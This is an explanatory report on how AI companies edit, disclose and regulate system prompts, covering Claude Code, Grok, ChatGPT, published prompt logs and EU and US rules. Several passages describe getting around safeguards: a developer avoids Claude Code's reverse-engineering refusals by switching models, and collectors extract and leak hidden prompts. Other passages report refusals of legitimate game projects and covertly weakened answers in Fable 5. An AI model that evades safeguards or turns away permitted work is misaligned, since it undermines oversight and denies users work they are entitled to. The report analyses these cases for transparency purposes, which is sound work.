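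The other blog page, *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis*, estimates that the numeric limits reduced output tokens by about 1.2 percent. If that was still true in April, Anthropic had accepted a 3 percent loss on one evaluation for a very small reduction in tokens. But the estimate predates the release of Opus 4.7, and the limits could save more with a wordier model.

Wu told Willison that new features go first to employees and some early customers, and that the team releases a feature only if enough of them keep using it. That test works for features people can ignore, but Claude Code users can't opt out of a line in its system prompt. Programmers who get slightly worse code will probably keep using the product, so measuring continued use would not have revealed the problem with the length limits.

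### Why the complaints were hard to read

Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March, for reasons unrelated to the length limits. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort. On March 26, it introduced a caching bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. These changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline, and Anthropic at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Its own staff and evaluations did not reproduce the problems either. Anthropic then introduced the length limits on the same day as a new model, which gave users another plausible explanation for any change they noticed.

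Users also often complain that a model has become worse when the company says it has changed nothing. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, users accused OpenAI in late 2023 of making GPT-4 dumber, and OpenAI denied having made significant changes. A company that investigated every such wave of complaints would often find nothing.

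InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from studying code before changing it to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her audit gave Anthropic specific evidence of what had changed in the model's behavior, though several causes could have produced the same pattern.

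Monitoring through complaints also depends on somebody watching the model work. One user quoted by InfoQ said that in an automated process, a drop in quality stays hidden until several steps later. The user was worried about Claude Code passing tasks to a cheaper model, but the point also applies to prompt edits. Another commenter thought it was deceptive for Anthropic to change the prompt after publishing test results obtained with an older one, and asked the company to at least tell users when it did so. A dated notice would also have let users check whether their trouble began on April 16.

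### Taking an edit back

Anthropic removed the length limits four days after adding them, whereas it had needed 15 days to fix the caching bug and 34 to restore the old reasoning effort. The faster fix was partly luck, because the company found the fault in the prompt through extra ablations it ran while investigating the earlier complaints. If it had added the limits when there were no complaints to investigate, the 3 percent drop might have lasted much longer.

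Undoing an edit restores the previous text, including any faults. After the reversal, a Reddit user reported that Claude Code's prompt still contained instructions to be brief, and InfoQ took this as confirmation that the word limits remained. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise" and "don't narrate deliberation", differ from the line with the word counts. They were more likely other instructions that Anthropic had never promised to remove, since the public prompt had already asked for brevity in March. The user also reported better results after adding a script to counteract these instructions, but that is one person's account of their own work.

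### What the companies promised afterwards

xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced new procedures after their own failures. The statement in which xAI did so in May 2025, which VentureBeat reproduces in full, is by far the shortest. A soak period, one of Anthropic's measures, is a fixed time during which a change runs in limited use before the company releases it more widely.

| | xAI, May 2025 | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
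|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Additional checks so that employees cannot change the prompt without review | Formal approval of a model's behavior at each launch, with power to block it even if the metrics look good | Broad evaluations on each model for every edit to Claude Code's prompt; continued ablations; better tools for reviewing edits |
| During release | Nothing announced | An opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases | Soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could reduce intelligence; more staff on the exact public version |
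| After release | A monitoring team around the clock | Notice of even subtle updates, with known limitations | An account on X that explains product decisions |
| Covers prompt edits? | Yes | Not explicitly; the commitments concern model updates | Yes, for Claude Code |

Each company's list of commitments addresses its most recent problem. xAI's problem concerned access, so it promised a review that employees could not avoid, but it did not promise to test the effects of approved edits. OpenAI had overridden its own testers, so it promised to give their judgment more weight. Its commitments don't mention prompt edits, although it had just used one as an emergency remedy. Only Anthropic promised to measure the effect of every prompt edit, and its promise covered one product.

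### Whether they kept the promises

xAI's monitoring faced a serious test within two months, when Grok probably kept running for hours after staff had noticed its antisemitic replies. xAI had said in May that the team would let it "respond faster if all other measures fail." Someone was evidently watching, or at least reading the news, but either that person could not switch the bot off or the decision took hours. The promised review step is harder to judge. By xAI's account, no employee rewrote the prompt in July, so the company could say that it had kept its word while the same kind of harm occurred by another route.

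Outsiders cannot easily verify OpenAI's main promise, because a launch that the company blocks internally may leave no public trace. OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini in June 2025, which shows that it was monitoring models after release and was willing to reverse an update, but that version had already passed whatever approval came before launch. OpenAI also promised to measure better how well its models follow the Model Spec, and the test suite it released ten months later, in March 2026, is public evidence of that work. An alpha phase would be visible, since users have to sign up for it, but OpenAI planned one only "in some cases", so an update released without it breaks no promise.

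There is more evidence about Anthropic, though most of it comes from its employees. In July 2026, Wu and Shihipar said that Claude Code now had a different system prompt for each model, so Anthropic can limit a line to the model it was written for. Anthropic had added the April line because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but the line also affected two older models. Shihipar added that cutting the prompt by 80 percent had taken many evaluations, and Anthropic reported its coding test results when it announced the cut. This is consistent with the promise to test every edit, although companies are most likely to test large, well-publicized changes thoroughly.

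When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt change had improved the results, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence." The team starts with outside evaluations it trusts, adds a larger internal set, and first checks whether Claude can complete coding tasks. It is also building tests for behavior that annoys users, such as telling them to go to sleep, or stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. It chooses these tests from user complaints, in order of priority. The tests keep known faults from returning unnoticed, but the team still relies on users to report new ones.

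An edit in October 2026 was a harder test of the new controls. Around October 27, users found two new sentences in the prompt that Claude Code uses with Opus 5.5. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Limits Claude Code From Recreating Video Games* reports that the sentences allow original games and games within a genre but forbid recreating a specific existing game, even under another name. Anthropic sent them from its servers behind a feature flag, without a software update, and users found no setting to turn them off.

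Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed the edit on October 30. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) quotes him explaining that using Claude to infringe intellectual property violates the company's usage policy. He asked people whose own projects Claude had refused to contact him. Anthropic had promised in April to limit changes aimed at one model to that model, and this edit applied to a single model. The flag would also have allowed a gradual rollout, but it is unclear from either article whether there was one. Users learned of the restriction from each other about three days before Osmani explained it.

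It is not always clear whether a reported refusal was intended. A business that makes digital versions of board wargames for clients complained that Claude Code had begun to refuse work it had done for months. The owner first called the projects licensed, then admitted that the publishers had not authorized them, so Anthropic may well have intended the refusal. By the owner's account, the work had continued normally under the new prompt until someone asked Claude whether the restriction applied. A test that only asked Claude to build such games could have missed the refusal.

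Other users reported that Claude Code would no longer help with reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions from the finished product. One developer got around this by switching to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK cautions that some of these complaints concern separate cybersecurity safeguards, not the two sentences about games. Users were again trying to explain a product change without knowing how many edits Anthropic had made.

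Anthropic's April promises may not fully cover this kind of edit. The company promised soak periods and gradual rollouts only for changes that might make a model less intelligent, and a model can pass every coding test while turning away legitimate customers. The relevant test would compare the share of lawful game projects that Opus 5.5 refuses with and without the two sentences. Osmani gave no such figure in his post, writing only that Anthropic would keep adjusting the wording to strike "the right balance."

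## Publishing system prompts

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat apps but not the prompt of Claude Code. The chat app prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, tells Claude not to reproduce song lyrics or draw known characters. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) described both rules the next day, using the text on Anthropic's website. In October, eight weeks after the release, users found the two sentences about video games in Claude Code's prompt, a similar restriction that Anthropic had said nothing about.

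### Who publishes what

Anthropic first shared a system prompt in March 2024, when it released Claude 3, according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. In August 2024, Anthropic began a public log of the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps and committed to recording changes there. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* called this a rare move for the industry.

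xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in May 2025, after the "white genocide" replies. Neowin (2025) reported that no frontier AI company had made such prompts public before, overlooking nine months of Anthropic's log.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts for the most advanced systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Little seems to have changed since. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems (*54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*). The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 3, praises Anthropic for publishing both its specification and its prompts, and lists no similar strength for any other company.

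| Company | What it publishes | What is missing | Date of latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dated log of the core prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps | Tool descriptions and other added text; the prompts of Claude Code and of Cowork, another Claude product | September 2026 |
| xAI | A GitHub repository with prompts for Grok's apps, the reply bot on X and developers' requests | Any update after November 18, 2025 | September 2026 |
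| OpenAI | The prompt of its coding agent Codex, inside the program's public source code | ChatGPT's prompts; text that OpenAI adds to developers' requests | April 2026 |
| Mistral | The prompts of its coding agent Vibe, also in public source code | The prompts of its chatbot | April 2026 |
| Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | None for their main systems | The prompts of their own chat services | November 2025 |

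Coding agents are the main exception to the secrecy, because some companies release the whole program, including the prompt. That is how reporters could read OpenAI's line about goblins. Companies that release their model's weights, such as DeepSeek, let anyone run the model with any prompt they choose, but DeepSeek's own app still uses a prompt that DeepSeek wrote and has not disclosed.

### What a dated record makes possible

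Outsiders can compare versions of a published prompt. Willison keeps a copy of every prompt in Anthropic's log, with each new version recorded as a dated change to the previous one. A program checks the log once a day and has GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, summarize any changes. He chose an OpenAI model partly because Claude's system prompt might influence Claude's assessment of the change.

Comparing published versions of a prompt reveals deletions, which are very hard to notice from a chatbot's answers. According to Luna's summary, between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 Anthropic dropped several rules meant to discourage users from becoming dependent on Claude. Under those rules, Claude was not to thank people for reaching out, invite them to keep talking, or repeat that it was willing to talk. Anthropic may have dropped the rules because the new model no longer needed them, as it did with much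 of Claude Code's prompt. The text alone can't confirm this, but it gives researchers who study emotional reliance on chatbots a specific change to test.

A log also shows when a prompt changed. On November 19, 2025, Anthropic added a sentence to the prompts of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two models already in use. It told Claude that it need not apologize to people who were unnecessarily rude, and Willison (2025) noticed the same sentence in the prompt of Opus 4.5 five days later. A Haiku user who noticed Claude apologizing less that week could have found a likely cause in the log, but Claude Code users had no such record in the spring of 2026.

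Readers can sometimes guess at a motive as well. The rule against reproducing lyrics appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. Nobody outside the company can confirm the connection, and readers could only suspect it because they had the rule's text and date.

Published prompts also show what a company tells its model about the company itself. The U.S. Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended access to both for more than two weeks. Willison (2026) quotes the passage about this in the prompt for Claude Opus 5, which tells Claude to confirm the suspension if asked and to give a fair account of the controls without offering opinions. Publication lets readers compare this with xAI's line of February 2025, which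 also dealt with a subject that was awkward for the company but told Grok to ignore sources.

The most demanding use of published prompts so far is the *New York Times* test of Grok's political answers, which relied on the dated prompts that xAI published. Such a test requires access to the model, so prompts become much less useful to researchers after the company retires the model they were written for.

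### Four tests for a published prompt

These uses depend on the quality of the record. A published prompt should include everything the company places before the user's message, and it should change when the deployed prompt does. Outsiders should be able to check that the product uses it, and the company should give a reason for each change. Neither Anthropic's log nor xAI's repository meets all four criteria.

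Anthropic's log is incomplete. Willison reported in May 2025 that it left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, and a commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, made the same complaint in August 2026. These descriptions matter because they specify what the model can do and when.

In September, Willison found another gap. Claude has a tool for ending conversations with abusive users, and the published prompt for Fable 5 required one warning before the model used it. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention the tool, so a reader comparing the two would conclude that Anthropic had dropped the rule. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, it described a fuller procedure, with several attempts to redirect the user and then a clear warning. It attributed this procedure to one of several blocks of text added after the core prompt, depending on which features are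 switched on.

A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, as Grok's contradictory statements in May 2025 showed. But Fable 5.1's answer was specific, and it fits what people had already noticed about the missing tool descriptions. If it is correct, the log was misleading as well as incomplete, because a rule that had only moved appeared to have been removed. Anthropic's documentation doesn't warn readers about this. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's page for the model, links to "the system prompt" used on claude.ai and in the Claude apps, as though there were no other text.

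The log also doesn't cover the API, the interface through which outside developers use Claude in their own software. This matters less, since developers write their own prompts and Anthropic says its updates to the app prompts don't apply there. But other companies add text to developers' requests. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, and his system prompt told the model to speak French. It gave the correct date in French, so OpenAI must have supplied the date in text he couldn't see. Another user obtained what seemed to be the rest of that text, including a default answer length of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison thought it was probably genuine but couldn't confirm it. He wrote that he would accept a hidden prompt much more easily if he knew exactly what was in it.

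xAI's repository covered more than Anthropic's log. By November 2025, it included the text that xAI puts before developers' requests, as well as prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the reply bot and a feature that explains posts on X. At least one of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that July was missing from the repository's history, so the Future of Life Institute was too generous when it described the repository that November as the full text used across the Grok products.

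An accurate repository of templates can still omit text that the model receives if other code adds to the prompt before the request is sent, as xAI says happened then. For its disclosure to be complete, xAI would have to publish the full text sent to the model, with users' personal details left blank.

### A repository that stopped

xAI updated its repository by hand. In July 2025, Willison argued that this process was clearly inadequate and urged the company to have the repository update itself whenever a new prompt went live. For a short time the manual process worked well. When xAI announced its Grok 4 patches on July 15, the edited text was already on GitHub for Willison to link to.

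xAI promised in 2025 to update its prompt repository regularly, but as of September 23, 2026, its GitHub page showed no changes to the repository since November 18, 2025. The company had updated several of its other public projects in August and September 2026. Researchers were testing Grok 4.3 in July 2026, so the repository no longer described the product unless xAI was running newer models on an old prompt.

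This may explain why Willison named only Anthropic in April 2026. The abandoned repository can mislead readers who don't check the date into thinking its prompts are current, because the page still describes them as the prompts for Grok and the bot on X.

Anthropic does better on timeliness. It has added an entry to the log for each new model since 2024, and it published the text for Fable 5.1 within a day of the model's release. The problem is changes made between releases.

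### One entry per model

Anthropic's log, *System Prompts*, listed 17 models as of August 16, 2026. The 11 models before the Claude 4.6 generation have 23 entries in total, so 12 were added after a model's first entry. Sonnet 3.5 has four entries and Haiku 4.5 has three. The six models from Opus 4.6 onward, released between February and July 2026, have one each. Either Anthropic has stopped editing these prompts after release, or it has stopped logging the edits.

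Anthropic explains at the top of the log that since the 4.6 generation, each model ID (the name a developer uses to request a model) is a single fixed snapshot, "so those models have one entry." According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, this means the company doesn't change the weights or configuration of an existing ID, and any updated version gets a new one.

This reason doesn't settle the question, because the guarantee concerns what developers get when they request a model through the API, and according to the log, updates to the app prompts don't apply to the API. Anthropic could therefore keep the snapshot fixed and still edit the app's system prompt. The log's introduction also still describes the prompt as "periodically updated", which may be true or may be an old sentence nobody removed.

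Anthropic edited Claude Code's prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.5 without issuing a new model ID, so a prompt can change while the model stays the same. However, the log doesn't cover Claude Code, and a different team may follow different rules for the chat apps.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic really did stop editing prompts between releases. It released six models in under six months, each with its own prompt, so most edits could wait a few weeks for the next model. It had logged edits between releases as recently as January 18, 2026, when it updated the prompts of three models. Making unlogged edits after that would have broken its August 2024 commitment for no obvious benefit.

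The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 offers a way to check whether the log is complete. The model's only entry is dated June 9, three days before Anthropic suspended it. If the log is complete, Fable 5 returned on July 1 with no instructions about its suspension and could have learned of it only by searching the web. Anthropic thought the suspension important enough to cover in the prompt for Opus 5 later that month. If Fable 5 had given the official account in July without searching, that would have been good evidence of an unlogged edit. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

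The freeze is the more likely explanation for the core prompt. Anthropic could easily confirm this but has not directly done so. Even if the core prompt is frozen, Anthropic can still edit the added blocks for tools and features without logging the changes.

### Checking that the published text is the one in use

The easiest way to check a published prompt is to test an unusual line from it. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 has an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog on it. The model is supposed to recognize Sonic, decline to draw him and offer an original character, such as an axolotl (a kind of salamander) on a skateboard. Willison sent Claude the same request and got almost exactly the same reply, including the skateboarding axolotl. Claude is very unlikely to have come up with this without the published example.

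A successful check of this kind shows that one passage is in use, but not that the rest is or that the company has added nothing else. xAI's February 2025 instruction affected answers about misinformation, so a tester who asked only about birthday banners would not have noticed it.

Kröger and Barkett's statistical method, which compares many answers to the same questions, could be adapted to check more broadly whether an app uses its published prompt. An auditor would ask the app a set of questions many times, then ask the same model the same questions through the API, with the published prompt included. If the two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain, the app would be using something other than the published text. No study seems to have done this for a company's published prompt.

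The answers in the test would probably differ even if the published core prompt were in use word for word, because Claude's apps add blocks for tools and memory. Anthropic also warns that changes to its safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests) and other infrastructure can cause small differences in behavior while the model stays the same. An auditor would therefore get many alarms with innocent causes. A pass would cover only the subjects the auditor had asked about.

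Outsiders have to rely on the company, or on someone with access to its systems, for a whole prompt. Publishing prompts automatically, as Willison proposed, would remove the risk of someone forgetting to copy a file, but it would not stop a company from deliberately deceiving people.

### Leaked collections

Where companies publish nothing, users have built their own collections. The largest had about 70,500 GitHub stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 22 contributors in autumn 2026, according to Trendshift's *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks* page. It covers ChatGPT with GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok, among others. *System Prompts Leaks*, a website for the same collection, also has a prompt for Grok 4.2, which xAI's repository would not have included if its last update was in November 2025. Another collector, elder-plinius, explains the motive in *CL4R1T4S*: "In order to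 trust the output, one must understand the input."

*claude-code-changelog*, by marckrenn, records the prompts and feature flags in each release of Claude Code. Anthropic keeps a similar dated history for its chat apps. But a record organized by release could miss or misdate an edit that Anthropic sends from its servers, like the one about games.

Leaked system prompts can be more complete than official ones. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) uses the leaked version of a prompt that Anthropic had also published. It treats changes between versions as evidence of product design decisions that companies don't announce.

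Leaked prompts are also less reliable because a model that repeats its instructions may paraphrase or invent some of them. One Hacker News commenter asked Claude for its prompt and found a note in its reasoning that it had quoted only some sections word for word and summarized others. The text may reflect one user's settings, and its date is the day somebody captured it, which may be long after the company made the change. Leaked prompts also come with no explanation. People blamed the "vibe" line in ChatGPT's leaked prompt for the flattery of April 2025 partly because they could see the line but not the retraining.

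Leaks may be most useful when the company also publishes its system prompt. If several people independently obtain a text that matches the official one, that is fairly good evidence that the company uses it, and any extra passages in the leaked text show what the company left out.

### The case for and against

The fullest argument for publication is the AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, which a group of AI forecasters wrote soon after Grok's "white genocide" replies. It argues that an employee or executive who wants to bias a chatbot quickly will edit the prompt rather than retrain the model, and that everyone can see the attempt if the prompt is public. The forecasters worry less about clumsy edits like xAI's than about subtle ones that make a chatbot gently steer users toward its owner's opinions or an advertiser's drug.

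In 2024, Google's Gemini drew Black and brown people as Vikings, American Founding Fathers and Nazi soldiers. The cause was reportedly a line instructing the image generator to specify different genders and ethnicities and not to reveal the instruction. The edit was well meant, but its writers hadn't foreseen this effect, and an outside reader might have spotted the problem.

One objection to publishing system prompts is that people who know the exact instructions can find ways around them. daily.dev's *The Open Source Project That Became an Essential Library* summarizes the view of a collector of leaked prompts, who accepts that the text helps people trying to bypass safety features as well as developers, but still prefers openness to secrecy. The best reply to the objection is that anyone determined to misuse a prompt can probably find it in a leaked collection, so secrecy mainly keeps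 the text from ordinary users. Prompts are also a weak barrier against dangerous requests, as the refusal experiments showed, and companies rely more on training and classifiers.

The objection is stronger when the text contains dangerous details. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a specification that lists secret bomb-making techniques so that the model can avoid them. The group would let companies redact such a passage if they say what kind of material it contains and have outside experts confirm that it contains nothing else. The same approach would work for a system prompt.

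Companies may also regard prompts as trade secrets. Writing a good one takes work, and OpenAI says it wrote the instructions for ChatGPT's study mode with teachers and specialists in how people learn. But users soon obtained that text, so secrecy gave OpenAI little protection. A prompt tuned for one model can also work badly for another, which limits what a competitor gains by copying it. xAI released its prompts under a license that allows anyone to reuse them. Companies have a stronger reason to keep tool descriptions secret, because they show in detail how a product works. This may be one reason Anthropic leaves them out of the prompts it publishes.

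The most serious objection is that a published prompt can give false assurance, because much of a model's behavior comes from elsewhere. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it deliberately weakened the model's answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, the safety document released with the model. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It added a Fable 5 entry to its prompt log on the day of the release, but the limits worked through safeguards that detected such requests. Someone who relied on the log could easily have believed that there were no such limits.

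The AI Futures Project accepts much of this objection. A company with a long-term plan to influence public opinion could train the bias into the model and leave no trace of it in the prompt. The group therefore wants companies to publish their specifications too, and values prompt publication mainly as protection against impulsive changes. The Fable 5 episode also suggests that disclosure can work wherever it is published. Researchers found the paragraph within hours and protested. By the next day, Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the limits visible.

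Companies could also publish one prompt and use another. The AI Futures Project replies that corporate law already punishes explicit lies, and that whistleblower protection would encourage employees to report them. This is a reasonable answer to deliberate fraud, but it is less convincing for the failures that have actually occurred. xAI's repository went out of date without anyone necessarily lying, and Anthropic's log left out text that the company never claimed to include.

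## Written limits on what a prompt edit may do

xAI broke its own promise when it let its prompt repository go out of date, but no law required it to keep one. Most of the written limits on prompt edits are of this kind. A company sets a rule for itself, and outsiders must either trust it or catch it breaking the rule. Governments have added a few rules that mention system prompts, though none gives the public a right to read one.

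### OpenAI's commitments on system messages

OpenAI has made the most specific commitments, under the heading of red-line principles in the overview that opens the Model Spec. OpenAI wrote the overview mainly for human readers, and the direct instructions to the model come after it, so the commitments bind the people who write ChatGPT's prompts and the model isn't expected to enforce them.

In the October 2025 edition, some red lines apply to all uses of OpenAI's models, while others apply only to the consumer products OpenAI runs itself, such as ChatGPT. In those products, OpenAI promises to be open about the important rules behind its models' behavior, and to provide further transparency "when we further adapt model behavior in significant ways." It gives system messages and local laws as examples. It also promises that customization, personalization and localization should never override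 any principle ranked above a guideline, except where the law requires it.

The hidden headphone advertisement would break a promise that is also one of the red-line principles. In its March 2026 essay, OpenAI promises never to use system messages "to intentionally compromise objectivity" or related principles in products like ChatGPT. thezvi compared the latest edition, from October 2026, with the one before it and found the red-line principles unchanged. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026), OpenAI also kept objectivity as one of its firmer criteria when it dropped most of its style guidance.

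These promises are stricter than the instruction ranking that the model learns, which lets OpenAI's system messages override user-level defaults. For example, since October 2026 the ranking has allowed a system message to relax the rule on controlling side effects, but doing so in ChatGPT would seem to break the promise about customization.

The promise may not reach that far, because OpenAI does not define customization in the overview. The word could mean only the settings that adapt ChatGPT to a particular person or country, not a prompt line that OpenAI gives to everyone. The objectivity promise covers system messages but not the developer messages that OpenAI can also write in ChatGPT, so a slanted developer message would defeat the promise's purpose without breaking its literal terms.

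OpenAI also leaves many users outside these commitments. It encourages developers who build on its models and administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles, but does not require them to. It reasons that anyone can use its consumer products for a transparent experience. This is little help to an employee whose company allows only one chatbot at work.

The exception for legal compliance is easier to defend, since a company can't promise to break the law. But under this exception, a government could require OpenAI to add a line that makes ChatGPT less objective in its country. OpenAI would still have to tell users about the change, which it says matters most when the change could affect fundamental human rights.

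OpenAI has published less about its procedure for prompt edits. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. The March essay doesn't describe a similar process for system messages, so outsiders don't know who has to approve a change to ChatGPT's prompt.

### What "intentionally" and "significant" leave out

OpenAI promises only that it won't intentionally compromise objectivity. This is reasonable because a company could not keep a promise never to cause any bias. A line in a prompt can change answers in ways its author did not foresee, as happened when prompts that stressed accuracy made models colder.

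Outsiders can't observe intentions. If xAI had made the same promise, it could have denied breaking it in most of the Grok cases of 2025. It could have blamed the February line on an employee and called the July return of the retired instructions an accident. The instruction to assume that the media is biased was deliberate company policy, but xAI could have said that it was correcting a bias.

That last defense is the hardest to answer, because people who slant a chatbot often believe they are making it more accurate. To prove a breach, a critic would need evidence such as an internal message stating the purpose of the edit, or a line so blunt that its purpose is obvious. The promise about customization does not contain the word "intentionally," so if it covers OpenAI's own system messages, an edit that overrides a user-level principle breaks it whatever the motive. That would make it a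 better standard for critics to cite.

The word "significant" lets OpenAI decide which edits it has to disclose. In April 2025, it expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle but had to withdraw it within days. The promise of "further transparency" also sets no deadline and doesn't require OpenAI to publish the text.

On January 22, 2026, OpenAI announced a "Personality System Prompt Update" for GPT-5.2 Instant in its release notes. OpenAI said the model's default personality would become more conversational and better at adapting its tone, and that users could still choose a different style. The notice didn't include the old or new wording, so users couldn't check whether the new text did anything beyond what OpenAI described.

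OpenAI was also late to disclose a change to GPT-5.2 Thinking. On February 4, 2026, it said that on January 10 it had reduced two of the model's thinking-time settings because users preferred faster answers. It had also lowered Extended, the longest of these three settings, by mistake, and was now restoring it. For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended got less thinking than OpenAI intended. OpenAI had changed a product default rather than a prompt, but the transparency promise could still apply because it mentions system messages only as an example, though OpenAI may not have considered the change significant.

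### Anthropic's precedence clause and xAI's missing text

Anthropic treats the constitution it published in January 2026 as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Any other training or instruction, including a system prompt, should be consistent with the constitution's wording and spirit, and the constitution prevails in a conflict. A line in the Claude app's system prompt that contradicts it is therefore an error under Anthropic's own rules, even if a manager approved the line.

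Under the constitution, Claude should not give Anthropic's interests special weight when it informs or advises people, and should help with a critical news story about Anthropic as it would with one about any other company. Claude may also refuse instructions from Anthropic that seem clearly unethical. In principle, the constitution limits a bad edit through both the people who write the prompt and the training of the model that reads it.

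The second limit is weaker than it sounds, because a model that has learned to follow its system prompt in nearly every conversation may not see a mildly slanted line as a reason to object. Anthropic also writes that it has internal mechanisms to stop its own official channels from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways, but the constitution does not describe them or set a penalty for a breach. Outsiders can check only the prompts in Anthropic's public log against the constitution.

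Grok has no comparable public text. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 mainly concerns loss of control over AI and misuse that could cause mass harm, not Grok's opinions. The closest thing to a public rule about opinions was the July 2025 line about independent analysis, but it was part of a system prompt, so xAI could remove it with another edit.

### What the AI Office receives

The European Union's rules come closest to outside review of system prompts. Its AI Act regulates the companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for these companies to show that they comply. The Code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

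A company that signs this chapter has to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Under Measure 7.1, the report must include the system prompt and describe the principles the model is meant to follow, how it should prioritize conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. An official can use this information to check the prompt against the specification. Outsiders can only attempt this check for ChatGPT by using leaked text.

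Measure 7.1 refers to "the system prompt", as though each model had only one. A model like GPT-6 Astra may run in a phone app, a website and a coding agent, each with a different template. Claude Code has had a separate prompt for each model since at least July 2026. A company could submit just one of these texts and reasonably claim to have complied.

Later edits are a bigger problem. Under Measure 7.6, a company updates its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Examples include material changes in how the model is used and in what it can do or tends to do, for instance through further post-training or new tools. Prompt edits are not among the examples, and an instruction to write shorter replies would almost never require an update.

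The chapter requires companies to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale. An instruction that pushed millions of users toward one political opinion might create that risk. But the company would have to reach that conclusion about its own edit, and it would be unlikely to do so if it had added the line on purpose. Companies also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Claude Code's word limits lasted four days and Grok's retired instructions ran for 16 hours, so either could be missing from a report that gave only the current text.

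Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter contains Measure 7.1, so the AI Office should receive a system prompt for Grok even though the public repository is out of date.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a supplier of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for violating the AI Act, so a signatory would not automatically face one for leaving a prompt out of its report. The reports are not public, and signatories publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

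### Federal purchasing in the United States

The US government addressed system prompts as a buyer of language models. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the models that federal agencies buy. Models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be ideologically neutral. Under the second principle, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

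The order also directed the Office of Management and Budget, which issues purchasing rules for agencies, to let vendors meet the neutrality principle through disclosure. A vendor can disclose its system prompt, specification, evaluations or other relevant documents, so it may hand over evaluations and keep its prompt private. The office's guidance, issued in December 2025, requires agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and collect enough documentation to judge compliance. Agencies can ask for more detail when a use requires it.

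The rule depends on intention, as OpenAI's promise does. But the order adds a test that is easier to apply, because anyone can check whether a judgment is readily accessible to the user. A secret instruction to favor one party fails this test, but it might pass if the vendor published it. Grok's line about politically incorrect claims was public in July 2025, so a vendor that published a similar line could argue that it had complied with the neutrality principle, though it would still have to meet the truthfulness principle.

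A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay the cost of taking its model out of service. Only a government customer can impose this penalty, and only for the product it bought. A company can sell agencies a version without its editorial instructions, like the business version of Grok that the *New York Times* tested, and leave the public version as it is. An agency that checks the documents only when it signs the contract would miss later edits unless the contract requires notice of changes.

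### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest models. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must state the model's intended uses and general restrictions on its use, but need not include its system prompt. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework. These requirements target catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage.

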